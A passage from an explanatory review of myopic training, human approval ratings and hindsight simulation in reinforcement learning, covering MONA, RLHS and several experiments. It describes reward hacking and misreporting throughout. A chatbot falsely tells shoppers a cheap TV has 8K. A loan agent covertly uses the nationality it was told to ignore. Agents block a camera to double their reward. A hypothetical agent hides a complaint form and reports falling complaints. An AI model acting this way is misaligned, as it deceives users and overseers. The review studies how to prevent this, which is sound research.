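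All the workers then rated the same opening step. Those who had seen the bad dog gave it an average of 9.8, those who had seen the alright dog −18.3, and those who had seen the good dog −10.8. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, but both differed clearly from the first. The workers seem to have rated the step by whether it improved on what the dog usually did. A first step toward a detour achieves nothing by itself, so they were presumably also judging where it would lead.

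MacGlashan and colleagues think that such ratings resemble a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward if the agent takes step a in situation s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the expected total if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose a third kind of email gets an answer 35 percent of the time. If the agent almost always sends the warm email, which gets an answer 20 percent of the time, the new email has an advantage of about 0.15. Once the agent has learned to send the blunt email, which gets an answer half the time, that advantage falls to about −0.15. The rating of the same email therefore goes from praise to criticism as the agent improves.

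This undercuts Shah's point that approval gives the agent a fixed target, since the ratings people naturally give change with the agent's behavior. The change need not do harm. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, one of the myopic methods that Leike and colleagues discuss, to use ratings that change in this way. COACH uses a person's rating directly to make a step more or less likely, and they prove that this leads to behavior that small changes cannot improve, provided that the ratings are advantages. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviors from camera images.

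People's comparisons seem to contain forecasts too. The usual method of learning from preferences assumes that people compare two stretches of behavior by adding up the reward earned within each. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this is implausible. Two agents in a grid must reach a goal, and every step earns a reward of −1. After two steps, each has a total of −2, but one has moved toward the goal and the other away from it. The usual assumption implies that people would be indifferent, but almost anyone would prefer the agent that is getting closer.

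Knox and colleagues suggest that people instead compare stretches by how far each falls short of the best possible behavior. This is also the advantage, but measured against an ideal agent rather than the agent's own habits. In earlier work, Knox and others found that this account fit a set of human preferences better than the standard one, and that learning with it took fewer comparisons. Probably neither baseline is right for every rater, but with either one, a rating of a step already includes the rater's opinion about the future.

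### What goes wrong when training adds up forecasts

If a rating already includes the future, ordinary reinforcement learning counts the future twice. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use a small example with three states to show how badly this can turn out. The states are a common state, a halfway state and a goal. The agent earns nothing in the common state, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε. Each step in the halfway state gives a reward of −1. From there the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

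Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1 in 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best the agent can do. The worst it can do is stay in the halfway state forever, losing 1 at every step.

Now suppose the agent learns from a person's ratings, which match the true rewards except that she gives the halfway state +1 because it leads to the goal. Staying there earns 1 per step, while a full round earns 21 in 102 steps, about 0.21 per step. Training over a long horizon will therefore teach the agent to stop halfway, which is the worst possible behavior by the true rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that when M is large enough and ε small enough, mixing even a little of a state's value into its reward has this result.

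Ordinary preference data can mix immediate reward with long-term value. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it and care about her health. A method based on the assumption that she chooses only by immediate reward will infer that she enjoys vegetables. Marklund and colleagues show that when people compare single steps from the same starting point, and choose by both the reward and the value of where the step leads, the usual method learns the value and treats it as the reward. They note that Christiano and co-authors saw learned rewards of this kind in experiments in 2017.

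One-step training on the same ratings avoids the trap. In the example, the values are about 0 for the common state, 18.6 for the halfway state and 19.8 for the goal. An agent that adds these up over a long horizon will stay halfway and collect 18.6 at every step. A myopic agent compares only the steps it could take now. If each step's rating is the value of the state it leads to, moving on from halfway gets 19.8 and staying gets 18.6, so the agent moves on. In the common state, trying to leave gives it a small chance of 18.6 and staying gives it nothing, so it tries to leave. It therefore follows the best strategy.

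The forecast in a rating helps the agent choose between steps, but the agent shouldn't be rewarded for the same forecast repeatedly. Long-horizon training does this by rewarding the agent for the prospect of reaching the goal at every step it delays. The myopic agent moves on, but only because moving on scores 1.2 higher than staying on a scale of about 20. A rater who overrated staying by more than that would leave the myopic agent stuck too.

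Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only their three-state example, but they point to similar behavior in Atari agents that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained on learned rewards in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to get past a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, because that is on the way to the key, and the agent climbed up and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward without catching him. Nobody trained a myopic agent on the same ratings for comparison, so these cases show that agents can get stuck this way, but not that myopic training would prevent it.

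How serious the problem is depends on what the ratings measure. In Marklund and colleagues' worst case, they measure the value of a state, which can be high even if the agent does nothing useful there. Ratings that measure a step's advantage relative to the best possible behavior are safer. By definition, the best step in any situation has an advantage of 0 and every worse step has a negative advantage, so the agent can't gain by stalling. Knox and colleagues show that with exact advantages, training over one step and training over a long horizon favor the same behavior. The long-horizon training wastes effort learning information the ratings already contain.

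Learned advantages always contain errors, which can give a loop of steps a positive total. A long-horizon agent will repeat such a loop forever. Knox and colleagues found that the two ways of using learned advantages performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs in small grid worlds. They generated the preferences with their own formula, so the runs test what follows from their account of human preferences, not the account itself.

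They use that account to explain why preference tuning works for chat models. If the learned scores were ordinary rewards, it would be hard to justify ignoring everything after the reply, because the benefit of a good reply often appears several turns later. But if people prefer the reply that leaves the conversation in the best position, the scores already reflect the value of the later turns, and a developer can maximize them one reply at a time.

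## The case for rating late or rating simulated outcomes

Training a chat model one reply at a time works well only if people can tell which reply leaves the conversation in the best position. A rater who waits can see what a reply led to before rating it, and the developer can still use the rating to adjust that reply alone.

Observed results are noisier than a good forecast, though. Suppose she sends each email once, and the warm one gets an answer one time in five and the blunt one gets an answer one time in two. Half the time the two results will be the same, and one time in ten only the warm email will get an answer. Waiting for results helps when her forecasts are biased, because more attempts average out luck but not bias.

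### Rating after the whole trajectory

In 2020, Ngo objected to myopic training partly because the rater cannot see the medium-term consequences of a step. Shah replied that a developer can collect the full trajectory, show it to the rater, and have her approve or disapprove of each step separately before the training update. He added that most deep reinforcement learning programs don't use rewards until the trajectory ends, so the rater could wait without any change to the algorithm. When he compared myopic with ordinary training, he assumed that the rater had the same information in both.

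Ngo thought this conflated two definitions of myopic training. In one, the rater does not judge a step by its effects, and in the other, the agent does not do its own credit assignment. Rating after the fact meets only the second definition, because each rating depends on what the step led to. Ngo argued that if myopic training is meant to stop agents from steering toward situations that the rater wrongly scores highly, the ratings must not depend on effects.

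Suppose an agent takes ten steps that together mislead the rater into thinking the result is wonderful. Looking back over the trajectory, she approves of all ten steps, so training reinforces them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, she would have given a high reward at the end, and the algorithm would have credited it to the earlier steps. The agent learns the same thing either way, because the rater has assigned the credit herself.

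This can happen without the agent persuading anyone. An agent whose job is to reduce complaints to a shop might move the complaint form to a page that few customers visit, then report a month later that complaints have halved. A rater who scores the move the same day has little reason to approve of it, but one who waits for the monthly figure and doesn't work out why complaints fell will approve of both the move and the report.

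Shah agreed that a developer who worries about manipulation over some number of steps should not let the agent take that many steps before being rated. He had more ordinary failures in mind, such as the boat that drove in circles. Ngo pointed out that someone who values myopic training because it blocks long manipulative plans cannot also answer worries about competence by letting raters see whole trajectories.

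He later called the late-rating method "semi-myopia". He accepted that it relieves some of his worries about competence but is more open to manipulation, and said that the exact tradeoff depends on whether people can judge steps by anything other than their consequences.

A rater can give her rating at any point between the system's first action and the final outcome. If she sees the next three steps, she will catch most mistakes that show up quickly. Those three steps won't raise her rating of a misleading plan whose benefits would come only after ten steps, but her predictions about the later steps still can.

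### Rewards that developers revise

Developers might delay their ratings whether or not doing so is safe. In an online discussion about a fictional company that trains a model called Alex, one participant argued that the company would by default compute rewards as long after the fact as possible, even if each task lasted only an hour, because later rewards would make Alex better at long-range planning. Waiting need not slow training, because the company could reward Alex immediately with its best guess and keep editing the reward as more information came in. The participant expected these edits to improve the evaluation of everything Alex did, not only to punish clearly bad actions.

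This is a prediction about a competitive company's incentives, not a report of what any company does. Changing a reward later is also harder than it sounds, because training has already used the first guess. The developer has to train on the old attempt again with the new score, or train a reward model on the corrected score so that it can rate later attempts, though both are possible in principle.

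Revised rewards can also reflect consequences that ordinary outcome training misses. A programming task usually ends when the tests pass, but a month later the developer also knows whether the program kept crashing. Another participant in the discussion worried that this might lead Alex to care about outcomes months away, which seemed close to what a major danger would require. Adjusting each step separately would not prevent this, because the corrected rating of a step already reflects the later result.

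### Forecasts that the assistant can sway

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) gives a reason for rating late that applies even to people who are good at forecasting. Their forecasts often rely on information from the assistant they are rating. Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot which of three televisions has 8K resolution, and it tells her that the cheapest one does. She expects to be happy with it and rates the chatbot highly, then learns that the claim was false when the television arrives.

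These forecasting errors all favor replies that raise expectations, so training makes such replies more common. Unlike random errors, which partly cancel out, they persist over thousands of ratings. Liang and colleagues call this a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once someone optimizes for it.

They compare two ways to estimate how much good a conversation did. Let U be the total discounted reward that the user gets after she acts on the advice. In simplified form:

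Foresight value = the average of U over the states of the world that the rater believes possible after the conversation

Hindsight value = the average of U over the states of the world that a separate world model predicts

A world model predicts what will happen in a given situation. The conversation can raise the foresight value just by changing what the rater believes, but it cannot change the world model's predictions as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of that model's input. Liang and colleagues think that even an inaccurate world model is useful, because its errors do not depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to distort them. The conversation still affects U through what the user decides to do, as it should.

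In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, the assistant talks with a real or simulated user, who then makes a choice, such as which television to buy. A world model simulates the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the user needed. The rater sees both the conversation and the result before rating. Training then uses the rating to adjust the assistant's replies. With partial hindsight, the rater learns roughly what a real buyer would learn, while with oracle hindsight the rater has all the relevant information.

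Liang and colleagues also prove that late ratings approach ideal ones as the rater sees further ahead. If she sees N steps of consequences, the part she has not seen can change the difference in value between two attempts by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount γ of 0.9, this limit is 9 when the rater sees no later steps, about 1.1 when she sees twenty and about 0.05 when she sees fifty. This can help a developer decide how long to wait before asking for a rating. The proof assumes that what the rater sees really happened, so it does not cover an agent that can tamper with the evidence.

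### The shopping experiment

The team built three simulated advice tasks, on shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses. In each, a chatbot sees a table listing the price and eight features of three options, and the customer has to ask about them. The table leaves some features unspecified, so sometimes the honest answer is that the chatbot doesn't know. The customer has one absolute requirement and, in some versions, also wants the lowest price.

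The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes. For each task, the team collected 10,000 preference pairs for training and 1,000 for validation. For each pair, the simulated customer visited two stores and chose the one with the better service. The training used no human ratings.

The researchers measured true quality separately, as the customer's utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one test, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The table listed two, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third television at $1,010 with no resolution given. Buying the $1,438 television scores 1, and buying the $1,860 one scores 0.77.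 The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that the $1,010 television had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television.

The table shows the main results. The simulated figures are for Llama-2-7B, which the team trained with a reward model fitted to the preferences. The figures for people come from a later study with Llama-3-8B, which the team trained directly on the preference pairs.

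| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: rating before seeing the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after seeing the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

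During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily and utility fell sharply. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, since only those customers score below zero. On average, customers would have done better to leave the store. Training the same chatbot directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model, left satisfaction almost as high, at 0.95, and lowered utility less, to −0.51. Satisfaction also rose and utility fell for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

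Hindsight still worked with a weaker simulator. Utility was 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes and 0.18 when the larger one did. There was some evidence that the effects reached beyond shopping. Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 on a test of spotting made-up answers before the shopping training. Afterward, it scored 0.50 with immediate ratings and 0.58 with hindsight.

In the study with people, 200 participants each used one of the two chatbots in one of ten shopping scenarios. They had to find a product with a given feature, could ask about features and prices from a fixed menu, and rated the service once they had decided whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep the product. Participants gave the two chatbots nearly the same immediate ratings, and a large difference appeared only after they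 learned the result. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings.

The researchers assigned the participants' requirements, and the participants did not spend their own money, so the regret rates may not apply to real shops. The evidence that a language model can stand in for human raters is also thin, because the further study that tested this covered only ten scenarios. The model's preferences matched those of the majority of 30 participants in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time.

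A more basic difficulty is that the fact hindsight supplied in this experiment was available all along. The chatbot could read a table of each television's features, but the customer could not. A rater with access to that table would have caught the false claims without waiting for a delivery. Liang and colleagues did not train a chatbot on such a rater's judgments, so their experiment shows how much harm an uninformed rater can do but does not separate the benefit of waiting from the benefit of being better informed. They also did not train a chatbot directly on utility, so it remains unclear how much worse training on hindsight ratings is than training on a reliable outcome reward.

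### The loan task and MONA's reply

Farquhar and colleagues responded to this work. They regard a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear as a case of single-step reward hacking, in which a single bad action earns a high score. They concede that MONA, their one-step method, cannot stop it. They are concerned instead with plans in which an early step sets up a later reward, and they think rating with hindsight would reward those plans again. They would keep ratings based on foresight and address single-step hacking in other ways, such as giving raters better help, which they consider safer for future systems with superhuman abilities.

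The evidence comes from a loan task in which a Gemini 1.5 Flash model is told to rewrite an invented application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan based only on the rewritten text. By design, the applicant's nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while whether the applicant has a positive cash flow predicts it only 70 percent of the time. An agent that ignores nationality as instructed therefore earns less reward.

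The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality. The agent trained with MONA and approval from a model that judged only the rewritten text reached roughly the best score possible without nationality. To check whether the agents were using nationality, the researchers changed it on each application and left everything else the same, including the answer that counted as correct. The ordinary agent's score fell a long way, while the MONA agent's score hardly changed.

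The team then kept the one-step updates but changed the source of approval. A frozen copy of the model read the rewritten application and made the loan decision, and the score for that decision served as the approval for the rewriting. The agent quickly learned to use information that its designers wanted it to ignore, and the multi-step hack returned. The agent could not coordinate with its later self because the copy was frozen, but it could still gain by influencing the copy's decision.

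This supports Ngo's argument that a one-step update gives little protection once approval depends on results. But the approval in this experiment was a score, and nobody examined how the loan decisions were made, so it was a cruder use of hindsight than Shah had proposed. A person who saw the outcomes might have noticed that decisions followed nationality, especially over many applications, or might have been pleased by their accuracy. As in the coding task, the designers also set up the experiment so that the hack would be rewarded.

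Farquhar and colleagues rank the possible sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. Two come between the forecasts and the extreme at which approval simply recreates ordinary reinforcement learning, with the safer one first:

- The rater finishes the task herself, in an accurate simulator or the real environment, and bases her approval on the reward she gets. The agent cannot profit from a hack that she would almost never complete, but it can profit by nudging her into completing one without realizing it.
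- The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the rater bases her approval on the result. With a perfect simulator, the incentives are the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect one at least cannot reward the agent for exploiting features of the real world that it leaves out. The developer could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator.

The loan experiment is a variant of the first of these, with a frozen model finishing the task in place of the rater. Hindsight simulation in the shopping task is similar, because a simulated customer acts on the advice and experiences the result. One of Liang and colleagues' failure cases shows the corresponding weakness. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The $950 and $770 models both had them, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model did. The customer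 bought it and got the racks she needed, so with partial hindsight she would have had no reason to complain. By the experiment's measure, the purchase scores 0.81 instead of 1. Oracle hindsight should reveal the error, since the rater would also learn about the products the customer did not buy.

### Where hindsight looks worth its risk

The shopping and loan experiments support opposite conclusions largely because the agents could affect the results in different ways. In the shopping task, the world model only had to report facts that were settled before the conversation began, such as a television's resolution, so the assistant could score well only by helping the customer choose a suitable product. In the loan task, the result was a decision by a reader of the agent's text, so the agent could improve its score by changing the text.

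Hindsight therefore looks most useful for advice that somebody can check against facts the agent does not control, such as whether a product fits, a train runs on Sundays or a repair fixes the fault. Programming is a good candidate when someone other than the agent wrote the tests and the agent cannot alter them. The benefit can be large in such cases, since even a crude simulation turned a harmful shopping assistant into a mildly useful one. The risk is also small if the consequences appear within a few steps, because the agent has little room to set up a misleading result.

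The case for rating late or rating simulated outcomes seems weakest when the agent can influence the evidence of its success. An agent that writes progress reports, designs its own tests or prepares material for another system to act on can improve the result that the rater sees without improving the work. An agent that writes emails is a borderline case. A reply is better evidence than the rater's first impression, but a misleading subject line may also get more replies. The rater would do better to wait until she knows whether the recipient was glad to have answered.

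Better simulators will not settle whether to rate simulated outcomes. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as AI systems get better at predicting the world, because raters will see more realistic consequences. But by the reasoning of Farquhar and colleagues, when the agent itself finishes the task, greater realism also brings the incentives closer to those of ordinary outcome training. Liang and colleagues also say that simple simulations may not be enough for complicated projects with many stages. To show the rater such a project through to its end, a developer would have to simulate most of the agent's work along with its effects, and the rater would then be scoring little besides the outcome.

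## What an error in the rater's judgment costs

A rater who scores steps by predicting their consequences will sometimes be wrong. The harm from her errors is easiest to work out by starting with a rater who makes none.

Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about such raters. The first assumes that the rater's approval of a step equals the total reward expected after that step if the agent plays perfectly from then on. Under this assumption, training one step at a time produces an optimal agent. A step's own reward plus this approval is the most the agent can expect to earn by starting with that step, so an agent that always takes the step with the highest total plays optimally. Farquhar's team uses the theorem only to show that myopic training can be optimal in principle.

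Optimal here means optimal by the measured reward. If the agent can game that reward, the highest possible total includes the points from gaming, so approval that is perfect in this sense would favor gaming. The method's safety therefore depends on the rater judging each step by how useful she expects it to be for what she wants, even when another step would earn more reward.

The second theorem assumes less. Approval is now the total reward that an expert would go on to earn if she took over after the step, and the expert need not be optimal. The trained agent then earns at least as much as the expert would from any starting point. If the agent chooses the step with the highest approval once and the expert does the rest, the result is on average at least as good as if she had done everything, because her own choice was among the options. The same is true if the agent also chooses the next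 step, and so on until it does the whole task.

Suppose the expert always sends the warm email, which one recipient in five answers, and turns 40 percent of the resulting conversations into contracts. The warm email is worth 0.08 contracts. The blunt email, which one in two answers, is worth 0.2 at the same success rate, so the agent learns to send it although the expert never does. A formal email would get answers from 60 percent of recipients but lead to hard bargaining. The expert wins only 10 percent of those negotiations, so her approval of the formal email is 0.06 and the agent learns not to send it. A better negotiator would win 80 percent, which would make the formal email worth 0.48, the most of the three.

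Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as zero steps of improvement on the expert and MONA as one step. A developer could repeat the process, basing the new forecasts on the improved agent's skill. Lindner's hope that better researchers will train still better agents seems to rely on something like this. But in each round, the rater would have to predict how an agent more capable than the last one would finish the task.

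### The worst case

Both theorems assume exact forecasts. In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee (1994) worked out the maximum loss that inexact forecasts can cause. They credit the result to Dimitri Bertsekas, who published a slightly looser version in 1987.

Suppose an agent knows the reward for each step it could take now, but has only an estimate of the value of the situation that each step leads to. The estimate may be off by up to e in either direction, and the agent takes whichever step looks best. Compared with optimal play, it loses at most

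2γe / (1 − γ)

The agent goes wrong when the estimate is too low for the best step and too high for a worse one. If each estimate is off by e, the agent can choose a step that is worse than the best one by as much as 2γe. The γ appears because the estimated values lie one step in the future. The agent can make the same mistake at every later step, and each time it counts γ times as much as the time before. The bound is the sum 2γe + 2γ²e + 2γ³e and so on.

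With γ at 0.99 and e at 0.1, the limit on the loss is 19.8. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 100, so an error of 0.1% of that total can make the agent lose almost a fifth of it. If the rater scores the steps themselves, as in MONA, and her scores are off by at most e, the limit is 2e / (1 − γ), or 20. Singh and Yee point out that such an agent does no worse than one that loses about twice the size of the error at each step, but it can lose that much at every step of a long task.

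The same argument weakens the second theorem. With exact forecasts of what the expert would earn, the agent would at least match her, but if the forecasts are off by at most e, it may fall short of her by up to 2γe / (1 − γ).

Only an unlucky pattern of errors reaches the limit. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) construct one in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*. An agent moves along two parallel tracks and chooses at every step which track to be on next. Each step costs 0 on the upper track and 1 on the lower. The true future cost is 0 from the upper track and 1 from the lower, since the agent can switch after one step. The estimated future cost is slightly more than 0.5 from the upper track and slightly less than 0.5 from the lower. The agent therefore chooses the lower track every time, and with γ at 0.99 its total discounted cost is 99, almost exactly the limit for an error of 0.5.

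An estimate of −0.5 for the upper track and 1.5 for the lower would be just as far from the truth but would do no harm, because it ranks them correctly. So we can't tell much about the harm from a rater's average error unless we also know how far apart the options are. In long tasks, a single step often makes little difference compared with the value of the whole, and a rater who rates how promising the situation is, from hopeless to certain success, may be too imprecise to tell a good step from a wasted one. Comparing two steps directly seems easier.

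Nobody can calculate e for a real task, because that would require the true values. But a developer can check whether the estimates are consistent. For each possible step in a situation, she adds the step's reward to the discounted estimate for the situation it leads to. She then compares the largest of these sums with the estimate for the current situation. If the two never differ by more than δ, then e is at most δ / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, estimates that are consistent to within 0.001 can't be off by more than 0.1. The check depends on accurate rewards, so if a rater imagines the rewards as well as the values, the estimates can be consistent and still be completely wrong.

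Singh and Yee also warn that this measure of loss can be misleading. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal a hundred steps away, and γ is 0.95. At the start, the goal is worth about 0.006, so an agent that never reaches it loses almost nothing by this measure, even though it has failed completely.

### Errors that average out and errors that raters share

The bound covers any errors up to a given size, but whether they are random matters a great deal in practice. Suppose a task consists of T separate choices between option A, which is worth 1 immediately, and option B, which is worth 3 at the end of the task. If T is 20, always choosing A earns 20 and always choosing B earns 60. The agent chooses at random at the start of training.

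A developer who sees only the final total can compare attempts in which the agent chose B at, say, the fifth choice with attempts in which it chose A. The totals differ by 2 on average, but the other 19 choices also vary, and each adds a variance of 1 to the total. With n attempts for each option, the standard error of the difference is √(2(T − 1)/n). For a difference of 2 to equal two standard errors, n has to be 2(T − 1), which is 38 attempts per option and 76 in all. The developer can use the same 76 attempts to compare A and B at all twenty choices.

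Now suppose a rater scores every choice by what it will eventually be worth, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The other choices no longer affect the comparison, and the standard error is √(2/n), where n is the number of ratings per option. Two ratings per option are enough, so ratings require 4 attempts where final totals require 76. But each of those 4 attempts needs 20 ratings, which makes 80 labels, compared with 76 for final totals. Ratings save attempts but hardly change the number of labels. For a task of 200 choices, ratings would require 4 attempts and 800 labels, while final totals would require 796 attempts and 796 labels.

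So the ratings are worth most when a single attempt takes an agent a day or involves real customers.

Less accurate raters change the picture as follows. The table assumes 20 choices and the same standard of two standard errors.

| What the developer learns from | Attempts needed | Labels needed | Final total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final totals | 76 | 76 | 60 |
| Ratings with random error 1 | 4 | 80 | 60 |
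| Ratings with random error 3 | 36 | 720 | 60 |
| Ratings with random error 1, all undervaluing B by 1.5 | 64 | 1,280 | 60 |
| Ratings that all undervalue B by more than 2 | No number is enough | No number is enough | 20 |

Tripling the random error multiplies the number of ratings needed by nine, but the agent still chooses B. If all raters undervalue B by 1.5, B leads A by only 0.5, and detecting the difference takes many more ratings. If they undervalue B by more than 2, its average rating falls below A's. More ratings then make the developer more confident in the wrong answer, and the agent chooses A and earns 20 out of a possible 60.

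Random error in the raters' judgments means that the agent needs more labels, while a bias that all the raters share limits what it can learn. Professionals who learned from the same teachers may well share such a bias. This is the worry about Go players and moves like Move 37. A shared bias about only five of the twenty choices would leave the agent with 50 instead of 60.

The example favors outcome training by assuming that the final total is exact. If the total also undervalued B, for example because the developer measured it before most of B's benefit had arrived, outcome training would also limit how well the agent could perform. The example also treats the choices as separate, so a mistake at one never changes what the agent can do at the next, whereas in a real project it often would.

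### Counting more of the real rewards

A developer who doubts the forecasts can have the agent count the real rewards for the next h steps and use the forecasts only for what comes after. The slides *RL and Optimal Control* (2019) give the general form of such a method, which chooses the actions that minimize the expected costs over the next few steps plus an estimated cost for everything after them.

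Each additional step replaces a forecast with a real reward and pushes the forecast one step further away, where its error counts γ times as much. Looking h steps ahead therefore has the same effect as shrinking the error from e to γʰ⁻¹e, and the limit on the loss becomes

2γʰe / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99 and e at 0.1, the worst-case loss is still 19.8 with one step. It falls to about 7.3 with a hundred steps, and getting it below 1 takes about 300. A slightly longer horizon therefore gives little protection in the worst case when the distant future matters a lot, but it can help a great deal in other cases. In the example with the two tracks, an agent that counts the real penalty for one more step never makes the mistake, because it finds that the lower track has a penalty of 1.

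Sun and colleagues prove a much smaller limit for a horizon of k steps, 2γᵏe / (1 − γᵏ), which is about 0.12 for the same numbers and a hundred steps. Their proof assumes that a single fixed strategy is best over the next k steps from every situation, so the forecast's error counts only once every k steps. This is a strong assumption, because the best action when two steps remain to be counted is often not the best when twenty remain.

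Their main argument does not depend on the exact form of the limit. An agent needs a horizon of only one step if its estimate of future costs is perfect, and the full horizon if the estimate is worthless. Between these extremes, the horizon it needs depends on how good the estimate is.

They tested this on simulated control problems such as swinging up a jointed arm and making a one-legged robot hop. They first trained an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning, recorded its behavior, and used the recordings to train a network to estimate the value of each situation. New agents then learned with the help of this estimate over horizons of different lengths. At each step, the training added the discounted estimate for the next situation to the reward and subtracted the estimate for the current one. Subtracting the current estimate prevents the double counting that makes Marklund and colleagues'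 agent stop halfway. An earlier theorem by Andrew Ng and others shows that adjusting the reward in this way never changes which behavior is best over the full horizon.

On the problems with continuous movements, agents with a horizon of one step learned very little. They needed a horizon of about 20 to 30 percent of the full task to do well. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the estimate, which came from recordings that covered only a small part of what a robot can do. A horizon of one step did better on some simpler problems. When the jointed arm received a reward only on success and had up to 200 steps, agents with horizons of 50 and 100 clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning without the estimate. On the continuous problems, even agents with the full horizon learned better with the estimate than without it.

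A person may forecast better or worse than a network trained on recordings, so the 20 to 30 percent figure does not necessarily apply to human raters. But the experiments show that a flawed forecast that is nearly useless on its own can still speed up learning when combined with real rewards.

### The camera and the boxes

Farquhar and colleagues varied forecast quality and horizon length together in Camera Dropbox, a toy world that *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* later reproduced. An agent moves on a four-by-four grid with two boxes. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole in the bottom left corner and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want it to push in one box. The attempt ends after 50 steps or when a camera watching the hole sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box, then push both boxes into the hole and earn about twice as much.

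The agents with longer horizons used a variant of MONA that Farquhar's team calls M-step myopia. Training adjusts each step by the instantaneous rewards over a window of M steps, plus the rater's approval of the step that follows the window. Rewards outside the window don't affect the step directly, but they can affect it indirectly, because the value of a step depends on what the agent will do later in the window, and rewards from further ahead have shaped those later steps. Farquhar's team expects this to be less dangerous than ordinary training, but says the effect is hard to predict.

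To simulate a rater, the team worked out the best way to do the task as intended and calculated the value of every situation for an agent that behaves this way. These values served as perfect approval, and the team added random noise to them to simulate worse raters. Because the noise was part of the approval function itself, repeated attempts would not have averaged it out. The team calculated the agents' behavior directly from the rules of the grid, without trial and error. The experiment therefore measures how errors affect the best performance the agents could reach, not how many labels a developer would need.

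With perfect approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box as intended, and agents with long enough horizons learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, the one-step agent failed at the task more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon still gave strong performance without hacking.

Noise probably hurt the one-step agent so much because the penalty for each step is small. Under perfect approval, moving toward the hole and moving away from it differ in value by only about 0.02, unless the move jams a box against a wall. A rater whose errors are around 0.1 can't tell these moves apart. An agent with a horizon of several steps will find the reward of 1 for pushing in a box whenever it is within reach, and this reward is far larger than the noise. As far as the description shows, the errors were also independent from one situation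 to the next. Human raters probably make similar mistakes in similar situations, which would be harder for a slightly longer horizon to correct.

The team also tried agents without any approval. These agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but they avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval did, so bad forecasts from a rater can be worse than no forecasts.

The results at longer horizons are harder to interpret because the gridworld calculation may not match the formula for M-step myopia. The formula adds approval once, after the window. For the gridworld, the team describes adding it to the reward before looking M steps ahead, which suggests that the agent collected approval at every step in the window. If so, the calculation counted the same forecast several times at longer horizons, and some of the bad behavior there may come from this repetition rather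 than from the horizon itself.

A horizon is safe only if it is too short for the agent to profit from the hack. In a modified version with four partly see-through boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without hacking. On larger grids, both the intended behavior and the hack needed a longer horizon. In real work, the developer won't know how many steps the easiest hack takes. Farquhar's team says she would have to estimate this number conservatively, and the more conservative she is, the more accurate the rater has to be.

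A longer horizon doesn't always help either, even by the measured reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which the agent makes a single choice between two paths. An agent that counts one step of reward earns 91 in total, and an agent that counts two steps earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce this result. The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the good path. The two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the bad one. An agent would have to count all three steps to know that the good path was better. The one-step agent chose correctly by luck, but a rater who knew about the 100 could have steered either agent to the good path.

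### Approval from a trained model

In practice, much of the approval would come from a model trained to imitate raters or predict results. Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Farquhar's team had released results from long training runs. By the end of those runs, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of attempts and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. The agent trained with perfect approval and a one-step horizon behaved as intended in 99.9 percent and never hacked.

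Heath replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers trained on sampled steps. One predicted the probability that a step went with the intended behavior, and the other the probability that it went with hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second. Heath varied the number of training examples, the horizon (one step or four) and the method for correcting overconfident predictions.

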